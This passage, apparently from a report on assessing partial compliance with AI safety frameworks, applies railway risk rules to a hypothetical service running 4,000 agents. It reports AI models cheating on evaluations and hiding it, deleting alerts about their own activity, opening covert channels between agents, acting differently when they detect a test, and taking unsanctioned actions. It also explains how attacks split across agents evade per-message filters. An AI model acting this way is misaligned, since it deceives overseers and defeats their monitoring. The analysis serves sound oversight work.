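| Scorecards of AI companies | Partial compliance as a percentage | Companies should manage severe risks | Published policies | Researchers | Scores of 8% to 34%, for promises only |

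The cases are too few and too different to show which kind of assessor does best. In nearly all of them, the required degree of protection was harder to determine than the harm. Boeing had set itself a numerical limit, but most of the other assessors had only words such as "similar" and "adequate".

### Railway rules for standards and reference systems

European railway law requires the developer to justify its reliance on a standard, one hazard at a time. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013*, as amended in 2015, covers significant changes to a railway. The "proposer", typically a train operator, a track owner or a manufacturer, lists every reasonably foreseeable hazard. It can show that a risk is acceptable by following a code of practice, by comparing the system with a reference system, or by estimating the risk directly. The independent assessor may not dictate which method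 the proposer uses.

Suppose an operator wants to replace the guards who watch a train's doors with cameras and software. It can rely on a code of practice to control a hazard only if the code is widely recognised in the industry or the operator justifies it to the assessor. The code must also be relevant to that hazard and open to the assessor's inspection. A recognised standard for door motors may specify how hard a closing door can press on a passenger's arm, in which case the operator needs no further analysis of that risk. But the standard does not cover the risk to a child whose scarf is stuck in a closed door. If the operator departs from the standard, it must show at least the same level of safety.

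For the scarf, the operator might choose as its reference system a metro where cameras already monitor the doors. A reference system must have proved acceptably safe in use and must still qualify for approval today. The second condition would exclude the withdrawn medical devices that makers can still use as predicates in the United States. The reference system must also have similar functions, connections to other equipment, operating conditions and surroundings. A metro with straight, bright platforms is a poor reference for a rural line with curved platforms and fog. Where the two systems differ, the operator has to establish equal safety in another way or add measures for the differences.

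Any hazard that neither route covers needs its own risk estimate. The process ends only when the system meets every safety requirement and no further reasonably foreseeable hazard remains to consider, so an assessor who follows this rule cannot stop just because a checklist is complete.

The proposer first decides whether a change that affects safety is significant enough to need the full process. It considers the worst credible outcome, how novel and complex the change is, and whether anyone could monitor or reverse it. It must also add up recent changes that it judged insignificant individually. This last rule addresses the gradual losses that can build up along a chain of medical devices or AI models.

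The regulation is harder to apply to AI than to trains. A signalling system may run for decades, so a reference system can have a long record, but companies replace AI models within months. Most hazards of a new AI system would therefore need a direct risk estimate, and the methods for making one are the weakest.

### Conformance and safety

Safety engineers distinguish a conformance argument, which breaks each requirement of a standard into smaller claims until evidence can support them, from a safety argument, which explains how the developer controls each of a system's hazards. The two can share evidence, but even a flawless conformance argument proves nothing about a hazard the standard's drafters never considered.

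Writing out a conformance argument is useful because it shows how the developer has interpreted the requirement. Suppose a framework requires trained staff to review every alarm, and a developer reports that they do. The full argument would have to include the claim that staff have enough time to understand each alarm. If each person clears 600 alarms in an eight-hour shift, they have 48 seconds per alarm on average, so that claim is clearly the weak point.

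Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is closer to a safety argument. Its main claims about misalignment concern harm, for example that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and it lists ways the analysis could be wrong. An assessor of partial compliance needs a safety argument to help establish whether a departure from the framework matters, as well as the other kind of argument to identify where the developer departed from it.

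### The procedure

The following steps combine the railway rules with the lessons of the eight cases.

1. Fix the version of the framework and its scope. Record the system too, including its tools and the number of copies that will run together. OpenAI had two published frameworks in August 2026, and only one of them required it to halt work on a Critical model.

2. State the intent of each requirement: the harm, the degree of protection and the source for both. If the framework gives no degree, use the protection that the original measure provided on the systems it was written for. Do this before reading about the developer's substitute, because it is easy to describe a purpose in a way that happens to fit the measure on offer.

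3. Classify the claim as compliance as written, inapplicability, equivalence, similarity to an accepted system, or a gap in the wording. This determines what the developer has to prove.

4. Compare causes of harm. List the ways the harm could happen that the original measure blocked, and check the substitute against each. Then list any new ways that the substitute creates. The slow network gateway in the EU example would fail this check because of portable drives.

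5. Weigh the evidence by how closely the test resembled real use, how many trials there were, and who ran them. Evidence that a developer followed a process deserves little weight by itself. Jackson (2013), in *5 Criteria for Credibility*, calls this an argument "by delegation", since a statement such as "we built it to the standard" leaves the standard to do the arguing.

6. Look for hazards that the framework never mentions. Start from the system and ask what it can do that the drafters' systems could not.

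7. Judge the whole. Check the mandatory core first, then allow trade-offs only between measures that guard against the same harm.

8. Set conditions and a date for review. Specify which changes would end the approval, such as a new model or more copies.

An assessor will often have to return to earlier steps, because a hazard found in the sixth step may call for another safeguard, which then needs the same scrutiny as any substitute.

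The sixth step has no natural end, but other industries have methods for it. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) describes how researchers at Oxford and SaferAI applied three methods from aviation, nuclear power and chemical plants to a description of a typical AI developer, which they assembled from public documents. The methods are used to find problems in how parts interact, even when each part works correctly. One gap the researchers found was that a named role could approve temporary use of a model before an audit had finished, but nobody was named in the public documents as able to withdraw that approval.

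The same analysis supports setting a fixed review date. Exceptions to access rules pile up, and staff remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything. Each decision seems sensible, so nobody reports a significant change, and the approved safeguards slowly disappear.

### A service that runs 4,000 agents

Suppose a company sells a service that repairs clients' software. Up to 4,000 copies of one model work on each job. One copy divides up the work, and the others write code, run commands on the client's computers and post their results on a shared message board. The company claims to comply with a voluntary framework written for a single chat model that talks to one person at a time.

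| Requirement | Stated objective | The company's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Test the model before release | No released model gives significant help with a serious cyberattack | Met as written: one copy, working alone, failed the hacking tests |
| Train the model to refuse harmful requests | Users cannot get such help by asking for it | Met as written: the model refuses 97% of harmful test requests |
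| Filter every conversation | The developer stops harmful exchanges that refusals miss | Equivalent: a filter reads each agent's messages separately |
| Report serious incidents within three days | Other developers can prevent a repeat | Met as written: there have been no incidents |

The pre-release test does not meet the intent because the company tested one copy but sells a team, like the provider with 300 agents under the EU Code. It should test teams of several sizes, perhaps 10, 100, 1,000 and 4,000 agents. If success at hacking is still rising between 1,000 and 4,000 agents, the company has no basis for a later claim about 10,000. The largest test would be expensive, but the company already runs teams of that size for clients, so it can't reasonably call the test impractical.

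Refusal training meets the intent only for the client's own instructions. A client who openly asks for an attack on a competitor will probably get a refusal. If the client disguises the request as a security check, the coordinating agent may split it into small jobs, such as listing a network's addresses, finding out which software it runs and writing a script that fills in a login form. Each job is ordinary maintenance, so even a model with perfect refusals would carry it out. The company could add a check that compares each risky action with the client's original order. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic raised a related concern in a November paper, arguing that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not reveal how a model behaves in real situations.

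The filter is not equivalent to the one the framework calls for. A filter on a chat model reads both sides of the exchange and has the whole context, whereas this one reads fragments. Suppose an attack takes 40 messages from 40 agents, and each message has an independent 1% chance of setting off the filter. The chance of at least one alarm is

1 − 0.99^40 ≈ 33%.

A reviewer who checks an alarm sees only one harmless-looking line. If 4,000 agents each send 500 messages a day, a false alarm rate of 0.1% produces 2,000 false alarms daily, so the reviewer will probably dismiss a real alarm too.

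The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models before release, says in its *Technical primer* (2026) that monitoring should catch mistakes, unauthorised actions and a system that "pursues an unsanctioned strategy". Only a monitor that reads the whole job can detect a strategy spread over 40 agents, so the company needs one with the power to pause the job. It should check the agents' commands rather than rely on their summaries, since the Oxford and SaferAI researchers warn that human reviewers tend to accept an agent's explanation of its work.

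The duty to report incidents carries over well, but the company has not shown that it would notice one. A person who gets a dangerous answer from a chatbot can complain, but nobody reads most of what these agents write to each other. Asking the agents about incidents would not be enough. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that AISI ran five leading models through 475 tests each, and all five cheated. When asked, the models named what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time.

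The company therefore needs records that the agents cannot alter. In one of OpenAI's simulated attacks, GPT-5.3-Codex found a leaked credential, entered the logging system and deleted the alerts about its own activity, according to *GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6*. The company would meet this requirement's intent if it had such records and someone to search them.

The framework also doesn't cover several hazards that arise when agents work as a team. One agent might read a malicious instruction hidden in a client's file and post it on the board, where thousands of others act on it. Agents might also find unapproved ways to communicate. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* says OpenAI's agents left messages for each other in an internal database during a security test and reportedly found another channel after researchers removed the first.

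Agents can cause damage without malice or disobedience. Suppose one agent deletes backups more than 30 days old to save space. Another pauses new backups while it moves a database, and the move takes five weeks. Both agents are following reasonable instructions, but the client ends up with no backup. Neither refusal training nor a filter for harmful messages would prevent this, so the company needs rules about which actions agents may take without checking what the other agents are doing. It also needs a single control that stops every agent on a job.

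The claim as a whole fails. The company can truthfully report that it met three of the four requirements as written, but it neither tests the team nor monitors its work, and both are essential for a service that acts directly on clients' computers.

The assessor could let the company start with teams of 20 instead of banning the service, if the company builds the new monitor, secures its records and tests a team of that size. The teams would work on an isolated copy of the client's system, and a person would approve each change before it went live. The assessor's approval would lapse if the company changed the model, added tools or enlarged the teams, and the assessor would review it after three months. The company would also do better to present a safety argument for its agents than to claim compliance, because much of the framework was written for a different product.

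### Tests that a model recognises

A test of 20 agents is useful only if they behave the same way with clients. An AI model may notice that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026, LessWrong) distinguishes this from evaluation invariance, which means that a model behaves the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested. A model with perfect invariance could recognise every test without making the results misleading.

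Current models do not seem to behave the same whether or not they think they are being tested. Anthropic had an investigator examine transcripts of its behavioural audits, using tools for reading a model's internal state. A judge found that the model had treated the situation as a test and let that shape a choice in 43% of the transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 and 36% of those for Claude Opus 5.5. As cheema objects, the company did not report whether this made Mythos 5.2 look better or worse, or by how much.

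In a 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, models took more covert actions, such as lying or breaking rules, when researchers removed signs of test awareness from the models' written reasoning, and fewer when researchers added them. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure...* notes that training against such behaviour may have partly taught the models how to take tests.

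OpenAI researchers found the opposite pattern in November 2026. They compared how often six models respected warnings in a safety test and in roughly similar real coding work. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), every model did worse in the test, by between 10 and 37 percentage points. Models succeeded in 61.3% of the attempts in which they correctly identified the test's aim, but in only 22.8% of those in which they thought it was testing resistance to malicious instructions, presumably because the warnings looked like part of an attack. An assessor therefore cannot correct for a model's awareness of being tested by taking a fixed amount off every score.

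A test also provides less evidence when the model recognises it. Suppose the company runs 1,000 trials without any harmful action, but the model recognises 800 of them as tests. If all 1,000 trials counted, the rule of three would put the highest plausible rate of harmful actions at 0.3%. If only the 200 unrecognised trials resemble real use, the limit is 1.5%. For 4,000 agents that each do one task a day, those limits are 12 and 60 harmful actions a day. Even 1.5% may be too low, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

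AISI's latest findings make it less reassuring to rely on monitoring after release instead. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that help monitors catch an agent doing something undesirable were weakening in AISI's tests of models before release, some faster than the institute had expected. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes one common monitoring method, in which a second model reads an agent's actions and written reasoning. The invented company would depend on a monitor of this kind, so its assessor should retest the monitor whenever the model changes.

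Better test results can also have more than one explanation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs of an AISI test of hacking ability. Newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this was due to improved training or awareness of the test. An assessor with less access than either should therefore not treat such an improvement as proof of safer behaviour.

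Developers are trying to make tests more realistic. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic builds some scenarios from real internal transcripts but also intends to keep other lines of argument for safety. An assessor could run the same task with and without obvious signs of a test. A small difference in behavior would make the results more credible. The assessor can also give more weight to safeguards that don't depend on the model's choices. An agent with no internet connection can't attack an outside company, whether it treats the situation as real or as a test, as long as the isolation holds.

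### Who has to prove it

The assessor may still not know whether a substitute is good enough. In that case, the claim fails if the burden of proof is on the developer and stands if it is on the assessor.

Railway law first puts the burden of proof on the proposer, which must identify the hazards, demonstrate that it has controlled them and sign a declaration saying so. An independent body checks the work. Part of the burden then shifts to the national safety authority, which under the European Commission's regulation may not demand further checks unless it can demonstrate a substantial safety risk. Another assessor may not reopen an accepted report on the same system, but a proposer that wants to rely on the report elsewhere must show that the conditions of use are the same.

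The reasons for making OpenAI bear the uncertainty about its model's autonomy also apply to other AI developers. Outsiders often cannot check whether these companies, too, stay within the risk limits they set for themselves, according to a letter AISI's leaders sent to the British prime minister in November, reported by Inc. Russia.

The strongest objection is that developers may be unable to meet this burden however careful they are, because nobody can prove that a new system has no unknown hazards. AISI acknowledges in its letter that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems, according to The Standard's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. A strict burden would then amount to a ban on those systems, including any that were safe. It would also protect whatever people use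 now, which may be worse. For example, a hospital that rejects an unproven diagnostic program may keep a method that misses more tumours, and nobody will have to prove that the existing method is safe.

To establish equivalence, a developer has to compare the new system with the older one, and the comparison can count the harm the older system does. The developer doesn't have to prove that the new system is free of risk. If it can't establish equivalence, it can ask for an exemption or a restricted release that will produce the missing evidence, as Zoox did with its first 50 vehicles. The hospital could run the diagnostic program alongside its existing method and compare the results before relying on it.

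This answers the objection well when mistakes are small and reversible. It is less convincing when a trial release could itself cause a catastrophe. In such cases the burden will sometimes keep a safe and useful system off the market. That loss is easier to justify when the people at risk would never have agreed to take part.

The burden of proof also needs a limit, or an assessor could defeat any claim by suggesting that something unforeseen might happen. Once the developer has made a complete argument, a critic should have to identify a particular way it could fail, such as the two agents that together leave a client without backups, and the developer should then have to respond. But the critic needs enough access to find such failures. On the railways, the burden shifts after an independent body has examined the system, and an AI company that has only assessed its own system has not reached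 that stage.
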